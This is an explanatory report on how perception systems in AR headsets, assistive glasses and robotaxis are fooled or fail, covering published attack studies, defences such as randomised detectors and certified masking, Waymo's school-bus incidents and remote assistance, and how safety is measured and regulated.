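Cheng and colleagues measured how manipulation through a headset affects reactions and awareness. They gave 21 people computer tasks that tested reaction speed, sustained attention and focus. In most tasks, participants practised without a headset, repeated the task wearing one that added nothing to the view, and then did it again during attacks meant to mislead them. The attacks targeted sight, hearing and awareness of the surroundings, and they disrupted performance. Some people also slowed down when no attack was under way, apparently because they had become wary. A wearer who has learned to distrust the display may therefore hesitate over a genuine warning. However, the comparison round had no virtual content, so some of the disruption might have come from any moving graphics,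 not just misleading ones.

Participants in that study stayed seated, but in *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people moved around a room wearing an Apple Vision Pro, which shows the surroundings as video. They thought they were evaluating helpful apps.

| Task | What the app added | What the 26 participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Virtual copies of real blocks | 22 mistook at least one copy for a real block |
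| Tidying a desk | Flowers that made a bin look like a flower pot | 22 gave up on throwing away the rubbish |
| Shopping | Attractive or ugly designs on identical goods | 22 or 23 let the designs sway them, depending on the product |
| Walking between desks | A table, a stack of boxes and a wet-floor sign | 23 walked round at least one, though only 3 thought any was real |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100% for the attacks. The 100% is for the blocks and includes people who touched a copy out of curiosity, and the stricter figure is 85%.

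Most of the detours in the walking result were sensible. One participant worried that a virtual object "might be hiding something real underneath", and walking round it added a few steps. On a narrow pavement, the same caution could take someone into the road. The bin is more worrying because eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual, assumed the pot was too, and never considered that a real object might be underneath. Someone who dismissed an obviously fake crate in the same way could walk into whatever it covered.

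Participants first blamed the odd events on bugs or the app's design, and none blamed an attack, although the cover story may have encouraged that. The study had no attack-free session for comparison, and its participants were aged 20 to 38 and had links to one university. An experimenter walked beside them in a cleared room, so we don't know whether they would have been more careful near real hazards.

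People also confuse virtual and real objects when nobody is trying to deceive them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20% of people in virtual reality sat down on a virtual chair without checking that a real one was there.

### False positions shared between devices

Several people can see the same virtual object only if their devices agree on where it is. A server usually stores the shared map. Each device sends the server camera images, motion readings and sometimes satellite coordinates, and the server returns the objects that belong at that spot. One wrong entry in the map can therefore mislead everyone who visits the place.

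Slocum and colleagues tested Google's Cloud Anchors, which let phones share virtual objects, by showing a phone a picture of a place on a monitor. The server often accepted the picture as the place itself, which let the researchers put a virtual object there remotely. Across six settings, from an office desk to a swimming pool, a second user then saw the object at the real location in 56 of 96 attempts. The number fell to 48 of 96 when the real scene contained clutter that was missing from the picture. The attack mostly failed in a garden with few flat surfaces, where legitimate users also had trouble.

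The researchers' most dangerous example used Mapillary, Meta's street-mapping service, to which anyone can contribute. They uploaded two sets of photos with the coordinates swapped, and Mapillary accepted them. Mapillary had no public augmented reality viewer, so the researchers reconstructed that step with a viewer built from its open-source software. In it, a "dig safe" sign appeared beside an underground gas line. They worked with Mapillary's permission in a closed test area, and no outside user saw the false data.

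The same sign could also appear by accident. Satellite positions can be off by several metres, which is enough to put a marking on the wrong side of a pipe, so a crew should still check with a pipe detector before digging.

A depth camera can help the server distinguish a monitor from a real place, much as it helps a phone reject a photo of its owner. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier on colour and depth images from a Microsoft headset. It had 84% precision and 80% recall on three scenes that were not in its training data. The classifier would not have stopped the swapped coordinates, because those photos showed real places. Many phones also lack a depth camera.

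### Describing a street to someone who can't see it

Camera glasses can read a label aloud or describe what is in front of a blind wearer. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, 13 blind and low-vision people tried a system called LifeInsight in six everyday scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded. A failure rate of 19% may be acceptable for finding a tin in a cupboard, where the person can try again, but it would be far too high for deciding when to cross a road.

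The errors are also hard for blind users to notice, while a sighted wearer can check an overlay by looking past it. *SceneScout* (2025), which describes street photos so that blind people can explore an area before visiting it, occasionally made subtle, plausible mistakes that its users could not easily check. *Real-Time Assistive Navigation for the Visually Impaired* (2025) cites a two-week diary study in which 16 people often relied on AI descriptions despite occasional mistakes.

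If glasses wrongly reported a clear road once in 1,000 crossings, someone who crosses six roads a day would get about two false reports a year. Even a correct description may arrive too late. The cloud model that Yang and colleagues used for comparison took 1.1 seconds to identify an object, and a car at 30 mph covers 15 metres in that time. Printed signs might also mislead the model, as they did in the driving experiments.

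A single success rate doesn't show whether the glasses tend to miss hazards or raise needless alarms. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey, argues that developers should report the two errors separately because their consequences differ. At the kerb, a false alarm delays the wearer by a few seconds, so the glasses should warn readily. Halfway across the road, a false alarm could make the wearer stop in front of traffic.

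When Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, introduced AI descriptions in 2023, it warned users not to rely on them for crossing the street. The warning is right, but the diary study suggests that some people will come to trust the descriptions anyway. The software should also refuse to say that it is safe to cross. It could still describe fixed features, such as the crossing button's position, and leave wearers to judge the traffic using their hearing, cane or guide dog.

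### Logging in and typing with the eyes

Someone wearing a Vision Pro headset can type by looking at keys on a virtual keyboard. During a video call, the headset shows other people an animated likeness of the wearer, called a Persona, whose eyes move as the wearer's do. In 2024, researchers found that an observer could analyse those eye movements to infer what the wearer was typing, which might include a password.

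The GAZEploit attack detects keystrokes by looking for moments when the eyes rest on one spot. SecurityWeek reports that it found 96.8% of keystrokes, and that 85.9% of the moments it flagged were real keystrokes. These figures measure how well it detected keystrokes. Working out which key someone pressed is a further step.

MacRumors (2024) reports that the researchers told Apple about the problem in April 2024, that Apple fixed it that July, and that nobody had used the attack outside the research. The headset now suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is open, so callers briefly lose sight of the wearer's likeness. Because no eyes are visible during typing, the fix works even if software for reading eye movements improves.

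## What makes a perception system harder to fool or confuse?

A perception system is harder to fool when its sensors fail for different reasons, when it reacts to obstacles it cannot identify, and when it keeps track of people who drop out of view. These measures add expense, computing time or needless braking, and none prevents every failure. Human help can also fail. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

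### Sensors that check each other

A second sensor can report a person whom the first one misses. How much this helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians and reports someone who isn't there 1% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the software accepts a report from either sensor, it misses only 1% of pedestrians but reports someone who isn't there about 2% of the time. If it requires both sensors to agree, false reports fall to 0.01%, but it misses 19% of pedestrians.

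| The car brakes if | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports someone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors do | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor makes the car worse at finding pedestrians if the software requires both sensors to agree. A majority vote among three sensors misses fewer pedestrians and raises fewer false alarms than a single sensor, which is a good argument for having cameras, lidar and radar.

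Real sensors do worse than the table shows because their errors are not independent. If lidar also misses half of the people whom the camera misses, the either-sensor rule misses 5% of pedestrians instead of 1%. A black coat at night can make both sensors miss the same person. Extra sensors also don't prevent mistakes that come after detection, like those Uber's software made with Elaine Herzberg.

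Tesla relies on cameras alone, arguing that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, and that when sensors disagree, the software has to guess which is right. The table shows that disagreement between sensors is a real difficulty, but a car with one kind of sensor has the same uncertainty and fewer ways to detect it.

There is some evidence that software matters more than the number of sensors. In the IIHS tests with reflective clothing, the Subaru did best with a pair of cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda, which also had radar, kept hitting the dummy. The Subaru might still benefit from lidar. Settling the dispute would require testing equally well-developed software with and without lidar on the same roads, and no such comparison appears to be public. The case for lidar is stronger for driverless cars at night, because lidar emits its own light.

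### Braking for things the software cannot name

Uber's software ignored an object labelled "other" unless it was directly in the car's path. A more cautious design asks whether a piece of road is occupied before it asks by what. Engineers divide the space around the car into small cells and keep a running estimate for each one, which they update with every reading:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if the cell is occupied ÷ chance if it is empty)

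Suppose a cell in the system's map starts with even odds of being occupied, and each of three laser echoes is three times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. The odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If a laser pulse then passes through the cell and bounces off a wall behind it, the odds fall again. The software can detect an object this way without pictures of it in its training data.

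Cruise's robotaxi had a measure of this kind, which finally made the car brake for the injured woman, but only a quarter of a second before the impact. The braking came so late partly because a cell doesn't show where its contents will go next. The software could treat any unidentified object near the lane as something that may move into it, but the car would then slow down for every bin and bush. A workable compromise is to do this only for objects that have moved since the car first detected them, as Herzberg had.

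The method also causes false alarms, because steam and drifting leaves occupy space too. It cannot help when a system needs to know what an object is. A car can avoid hitting a school bus without recognising it, but to obey the bus's stop arm, it has to recognise both the bus and the arm.

### Keeping hold of someone who vanishes

Uber's later software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This requires storing a few numbers per object and takes almost no computing time. Handling an object that disappears altogether is harder, because the tracker has to distinguish a missed detection from a person who has left.

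The way an object disappears from view can help software detect an attack. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for camera-based detectors against printed patterns that hide objects. A car that drives away shrinks in the image, and a person who walks behind a van vanishes bit by bit, but a pattern that begins to work at a certain distance makes the whole object vanish at once. When that happens, the software keeps estimating the object's position for three frames. If the detector has not found the object again by then, the software tries up to ten altered versions of the detector, one at a time, until one finds the object near the estimated position.

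Waiting three frames before running the extra detectors is a compromise. In outdoor tests, the pattern succeeded in 3.3% of frames when the software waited one frame, 5.8% when it waited three and 7.9% when it waited five, but waiting only one frame set off the extra detectors at almost every momentary miss. On a small onboard computer, the system processed about 69 images a second in normal driving and 14 under attack, which Wu and colleagues consider fast enough. It cannot protect someone the detector has never found, because it has no track of that person.

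A tracker also needs a rule for how long to keep a person it can no longer detect. Someone walking at an ordinary pace could be up to about 3 metres from where they were last seen after two seconds, and 7 metres after five, enough to cover both lanes of an ordinary road. It is better to treat that area as possibly occupied only until the sensors find it empty, because a car that braked for all of it would often stop for people who had gone indoors. Under this rule, the San Francisco robotaxi would have had a reason to slow during the 1.2 seconds between losing track of the woman and her landing in its lane.

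### Training on rare and hostile examples

Engineers can add the scenes that a detector handles badly to its training data. They find these scenes in fleet recordings, stage them with dummies, or generate them in simulation. This is the natural response to the failure of Cruise's software, which detected legs under the car but never classified them. However, someone has to think of the scene or wait for it to happen. Too many odd examples can also make the detector mistake ordinary clutter for people.

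Adversarial training does the same with hostile patterns. At each step, the engineers compute the pattern that does most damage to the current detector and then train the detector to withstand it:

best detector = the one that minimises the average, over images x, of the largest error that any allowed pattern can cause on x

Engineers who train a detector to resist attacks choose the sizes, positions and types of object to train on, but an attacker can choose others. Wu and colleagues found that detectors trained this way did poorly against attacks missing from their training. The detectors also lost some accuracy on ordinary photos, although they ran as fast as before.

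Wu and colleagues instead keep changing the detector and the image so that the attacker has no fixed target. For every frame, their software uses random numbers to create new, slightly different versions of the detector, and it shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image differently for each version. They assume that the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. In a test on photos of stop signs, the attack pattern succeeded in 73% of images against the ordinary detector, 61% when only the detector changed, 50% when only the pixels were shuffled, and 20% when both defenses were used.

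That gain brought more false alarms, because the software accepted anything that any of the ten versions reported, and average precision on ordinary photos fell from 56% to 42%. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by measuring how much the versions disagreed. The versions tend to disagree about a real object under attack, with some scoring it high and others low, but they tend to agree about a harmless false alarm. The software therefore keeps a doubtful detection only if it is among the ten on which the versions disagree most.

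### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence is one whose designers can prove that a defined class of attacks will fail. ObjectSeeker, which Wu and colleagues used for comparison, covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the detector, moves the mask and repeats, then combines the results. The guarantee behind masking defences is this:

No patch of the stated size can hide the person, whatever is printed on it, if for every possible patch position some mask covers the patch completely and the detector still finds the person in the masked image.

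If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked image is the same whatever the pattern was, so the pattern cannot affect the result for that image. For the proof to hold, the software must also keep the detection when it combines the results.

Each condition limits how useful the guarantee is on a road. It covers one patch up to a certain size, so it does not cover a patterned outfit. The detection that survives may cover only part of the person. The proof also applies to only one person in one image, so researchers report certified recall, the share of all the people in a test set for whom the proof holds. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the proof holds for 30 of them, certified recall is 30%. The other 50 detected pedestrians may also be safe, but this has not been proved. Small or distant pedestrians should be the hardest to certify, because a mask that covers the patch also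 covers most of the person.

Randomised smoothing gives another kind of guarantee. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. That answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and chances of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64 if each colour of a pixel runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. So the guarantee covers faint changes spread over the whole image, but a printed patch far exceeds its limit.

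Masking is also slow. Wu and colleagues measured how much several defences reduce a small detector's performance on ordinary photos without an attack, and the table shows their results.

| Defence | Average precision | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 1 |
| Smoothing out sharp detail | 47.2% | 1.1 |
| Finding and removing patches | 55.8% | 5.6 |
| Adversarial training on patched people | 53.9% | 1 |
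| Ten random versions at once | 54.1% | 13.1 |
| ObjectSeeker's masks | 55.7% | 96.6 |

ObjectSeeker hardly reduces accuracy, but it takes nearly 97 times the computing time, so the same onboard computer would need about 1.4 seconds for each image. At 45 mph the car travels 29 metres in that time, the same distance it needs to brake to a stop. The first of the faster defences misses patterns with smooth textures, and the second misses realistic patches with irregular shapes. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival defence and cover only one small detector, but the slowdown is large enough that a car maker would have to consider it.

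### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

A runtime monitor checks the perception system while the car is driving and warns when its output may be wrong. Warning signs include disagreement between detector versions, an image unlike anything in the training data, a camera dazzled by the sun, and a label that keeps changing, as it did for Herzberg.

At ten frames a second, even a monitor that wrongly flags only one frame in 1,000 gives 36 false warnings an hour. Waiting for several suspect frames in a row reduces that number, but each extra frame delays real warnings.

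A warning also has to change what the car does. If Wu and colleagues' software fails to recover a vanished object for long enough, it gives a warning and switches off its extra detectors to save computing power. The object may never have been there, or the attack may have beaten the defence. The software cannot tell which, so the car should drive as if the object might still be there.

### Slowing down when unsure

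A slower car needs less from its perception system. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which a car can still stop within the distance d that it knows to be clear:

speed = a × (√(t² + 2d ÷ a) − t)

With a delay t of 0.3 seconds and braking a of 7 metres per second squared, as before, the results are:

| Distance known to be clear | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 15 mph |
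| 10 m | 22 mph |
| 20 m | 33 mph |
| 35 m | 45 mph |

Slowing down when the software is uncertain works whether the uncertainty comes from a dark coat, a blocked view or a printed pattern. But it makes journeys longer and raises the risk of being hit from behind, and passengers will not accept a car that crawls whenever its software is slightly unsure.

Slowing for a hazard also does little good if the car then drives into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might slow but still drive into the water after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

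### When the car asks a person

If the software is still unsure after slowing down, it can ask a person for help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin where this went wrong. The account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

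The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The perception system correctly stopped the car and sent a human agent the right question. The agent's answer then led to a violation, and the NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong.

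In a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that its agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer a request within seconds and then return to a pool that serves the whole fleet. About 70 are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The car can reject their advice, and Waymo says that most requests resolve themselves before an agent replies. Tesla, by contrast, told the senator in a letter that its staff can, as a last resort, drive a stopped car remotely at up to 10 mph.

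*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That is right, but the assurance was always narrower than it sounded. A car can refuse a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. When it asks a remote operator a question because it can't determine the answer itself, it has much less basis for rejecting the reply.

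The report also covers whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. Only the half of the staff who work in the Philippines lack US licences, and Waymo put the delay for its American staff at 0.15 seconds each way, much shorter than the time a bus spends loading.

A better design would make a "no" count for less. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and agents answer wrongly one time in 50. After a "no", the odds that the signals are active are:

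(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.08

That is still about a 1 in 13 chance of driving past a bus while children are crossing. A second agent with the same error rate would reduce it to about 1 in 600, but only if the two did not misread the same unclear video in the same way. The right fallback here would have been to wait until the car itself detected that the arms had folded, which would have taken perhaps a minute.

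Remote staff are still useful. The agent in Santa Monica called 911, which the car could not do. Outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on such help, because all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often their staff step in.

### A recall for a different cause

By then Waymo had recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA began a formal evaluation in October 2025, after a robotaxi in Georgia passed a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

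NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars have a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. As with Cruise's pull-over rule, a reasonable measure against blocking traffic made the car move when it should have stayed still.

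Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop driving during school hours, as the Austin school district wanted, and cited 19 incidents that the district had counted. Either the police did not cite every violation, or some had a cause other than this fault.

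Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district replied that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's memo of 20 November, which demanded that the cars stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined. Those five incidents are weak evidence that the update failed, because it did not reach every car until 17 November.

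The later cases are stronger. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on 19 December a Waymo drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, including one involving the bus on East Oltorf Street and another, two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

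NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the remedy had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published in The Straits Times.

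The correction could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, while the query covers almost a year afterwards. If there had been 12 incidents in the nine weeks and 15 in the following 50, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. A lower rate would still not be a remedy if cars kept passing stopped school buses. A lack of citations also doesn't show that there were no violations, because someone has to record a violation before it can be cited. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations, while Atlanta's schools depend largely on people noticing them.

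Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also hard to check. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, and five drivers did so beside the Waymo on 12 January. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Neither side has published the share of school-bus stops at which Waymo's cars failed, which would settle the question.

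### Testing for the failure itself

Waymo found a cause and removed it, but its cars went on passing school buses. On 12 January the car moved off because of a person's answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the priority-vehicle rule was involved, so the correction may have worked as designed without ending the violations. A test for the faulty rule would have missed violations with other causes, so it is more useful to test whether the car ever passes a school bus with its stop arms out, for any reason.

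Such a test has to cover everything that can make the car move, including remote staff. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. That was a sensible way to check whether the software recognises different buses. To catch the failure of 12 January, the testers would also have needed other cars driving past the bus and a remote agent deliberately giving the wrong answer. The car would have passed only if it stayed where it was.

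Staged tests are also too few to find a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 500, the chance that 100 staged stops reveal nothing is:

(499 ÷ 500)^100 ≈ 82%

Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so it could look for the remaining failures in its own recordings. If someone checked every encounter against the position of the stop arms, and not only the ones that led to a complaint, the chance of missing a fault of that size over 3,000 encounters would be less than 1 in 300.

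The same test has to run again before every release, because this fault arrived with an update to something else. In the August release, a change in how the cars predicted other vehicles affected how they behaved at a bus stop. Waymo told the senator that in every release cycle it checks that the system refuses unsafe path suggestions as designed. The August fault shows that such checks also have to cover what the cars actually do.

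Until a fix is proven, the company can also keep its cars away from the danger. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers back in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to route around them. Shutting down for the hours the district wanted would have stopped Waymo's service for about eight hours every school day. Avoiding streets with a loading bus would have interrupted service far less, and it would have worked regardless of why the cars were moving.

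## How is a perception system shown to be safe enough, and what does the law require?

A test score cannot show that a perception system is safe enough, because fatal errors are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Developers rely instead on crash records from hundreds of millions of miles and on a safety case, a structured written argument with evidence for each claim. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to produce either one before it deploys a driverless car. A UN regulation adopted in June requires a safety case but has not yet taken effect.

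### Why a perfect score proves so little

Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test set. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, a shortcut for events that have not happened at all. If an event has a small chance r in each trial, and the trials are independent, then

chance of no events in n trials ≈ e^(−r × n)

That chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so after n trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n.

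At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day would miss 1,000 of them. Most of those misses would be harmless, but the miss rate doesn't show how many would last long enough to matter. The test set used to measure it may also include no one wearing reflective strips.

The same arithmetic works for deaths per mile. Roughly one person dies in US traffic for every hundred million miles driven, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025). A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Each death raises the number of miles needed, even if another driver caused it, because the human rate includes such deaths.

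| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 470 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 780 million |

Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death, when it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. It now gives more than 500,000, and its published mileage grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Those reports were three months apart, so at that rate 300 million miles would take about a year and a half.

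Few versions of the software stay on the road that long. Strictly, the count should restart whenever an update could change how the car treats people. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because each has too few on its own. Pooling is fair if every release is at least as safe as the one before. The August 2025 release was not, as Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after it.

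### Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo has by far the largest public record, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities through June 2026. The company compares its injury crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
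|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The last column gives rough 95% intervals calculated from Waymo's counts. They treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Waymo's own staff produced these figures and wrote the peer-reviewed paper behind the method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). The raw data are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

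The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 977 crashes and other incidents from 2021 to 2024. They kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and compared them with police records of human drivers' crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%).

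The study found too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers for either group. It found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, a rate 0.24 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. It found three with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Both intervals include no improvement. The pedestrian interval also includes Waymo's claimed 93% reduction, but the cyclist interval excludes its claimed 86% reduction, which would be a rate of about 0.14 times the human one. These results don't directly contradict Waymo's, because Waymo counts only crashes in which someone was injured and its figures cover more than five times as many miles. IIHS is fairly independent, although Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

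### How much depends on the human figure

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports for the whole urban area without either adjustment.

Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, 90% below its benchmark. If we use the IIHS figure and add the same allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction is about 64%. Waymo's weighting makes sense in principle, since a mile downtown is riskier than one in a suburb, but much of the 90% reduction comes from that choice. A 64% reduction would still be impressive.

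Critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that much of the gain may come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars also have. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers the objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general. But the comparison with recent models still includes drivers who were drunk or on their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless car "safe", because the comparison is with how people drive on average, not how well they could drive.

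Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was inside the Waymo to be hurt. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. That is a good reply, and empty cars can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles driven by people in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. That rate is higher than the national one because it counts each vehicle involved and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had been in at most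 one. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately, and it groups them with serious injuries.

A small number of crashes can also make Waymo look dangerous. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes objects that a single incident accounts for a third of the statistical case, which implies there were only three crashes. With three crashes, the true ratio could be from about 0.3 to 4.4.

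These figures don't cover other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A crash rate also doesn't isolate perception, because a car that fails to detect people can have a clean record on empty roads until it moves to a crowded one.

### What goes into a safety case

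A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car will not hit people who step into the road", and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. These might be that the detector finds a person in dark clothes at 60 metres, the tracker keeps her when a van hides her for a second, the planner allows for people crossing anywhere, and the brakes act in time. The writers must also state their assumptions. Uber's would have had to write that nobody crosses North Mill Avenue away from a crosswalk, and any of the company's operators in Tempe could have told them this was false.

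Three industry standards bear on what such an argument should contain about perception:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera dazzled by low sun is working as designed, and so was Uber's software when it assigned a crossing pedestrian no goal. Engineers have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, test the ones they know, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.
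- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers parts of a vehicle that use AI. Engineers derive requirements for the model from the harm it could do, then show that the training and test data match them. For a pedestrian detector, that should mean asking how many children, and how many people lying on the ground, the data contain.
- UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, and calls for an independent assessment. It also expects the company to keep measuring after release whether its claims still hold. It has no pass mark. Koopman, who led the drafting, is therefore not a neutral judge of its value.

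A safety case can cover things that mileage can't, such as a software version released yesterday or an event that has not happened yet. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork.

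Waymo says it checks each candidate release against acceptance criteria and includes its test results in the safety case, but its safety page does not give the criteria. The list of claims that turned out to be false would be the most useful thing for outsiders to see, and Waymo's would now include one about school buses.

### The American braking rule and crash reports

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests automated driving as such. The closest thing to a legal test of perception is FMVSS 127, a 2024 NHTSA rule that requires automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection on new cars and light trucks. The systems must work in daylight and in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024) and respond to pedestrians at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). One test hides the pedestrian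 behind an obstruction, and others check that the car does not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or for vehicles parked on either side. NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

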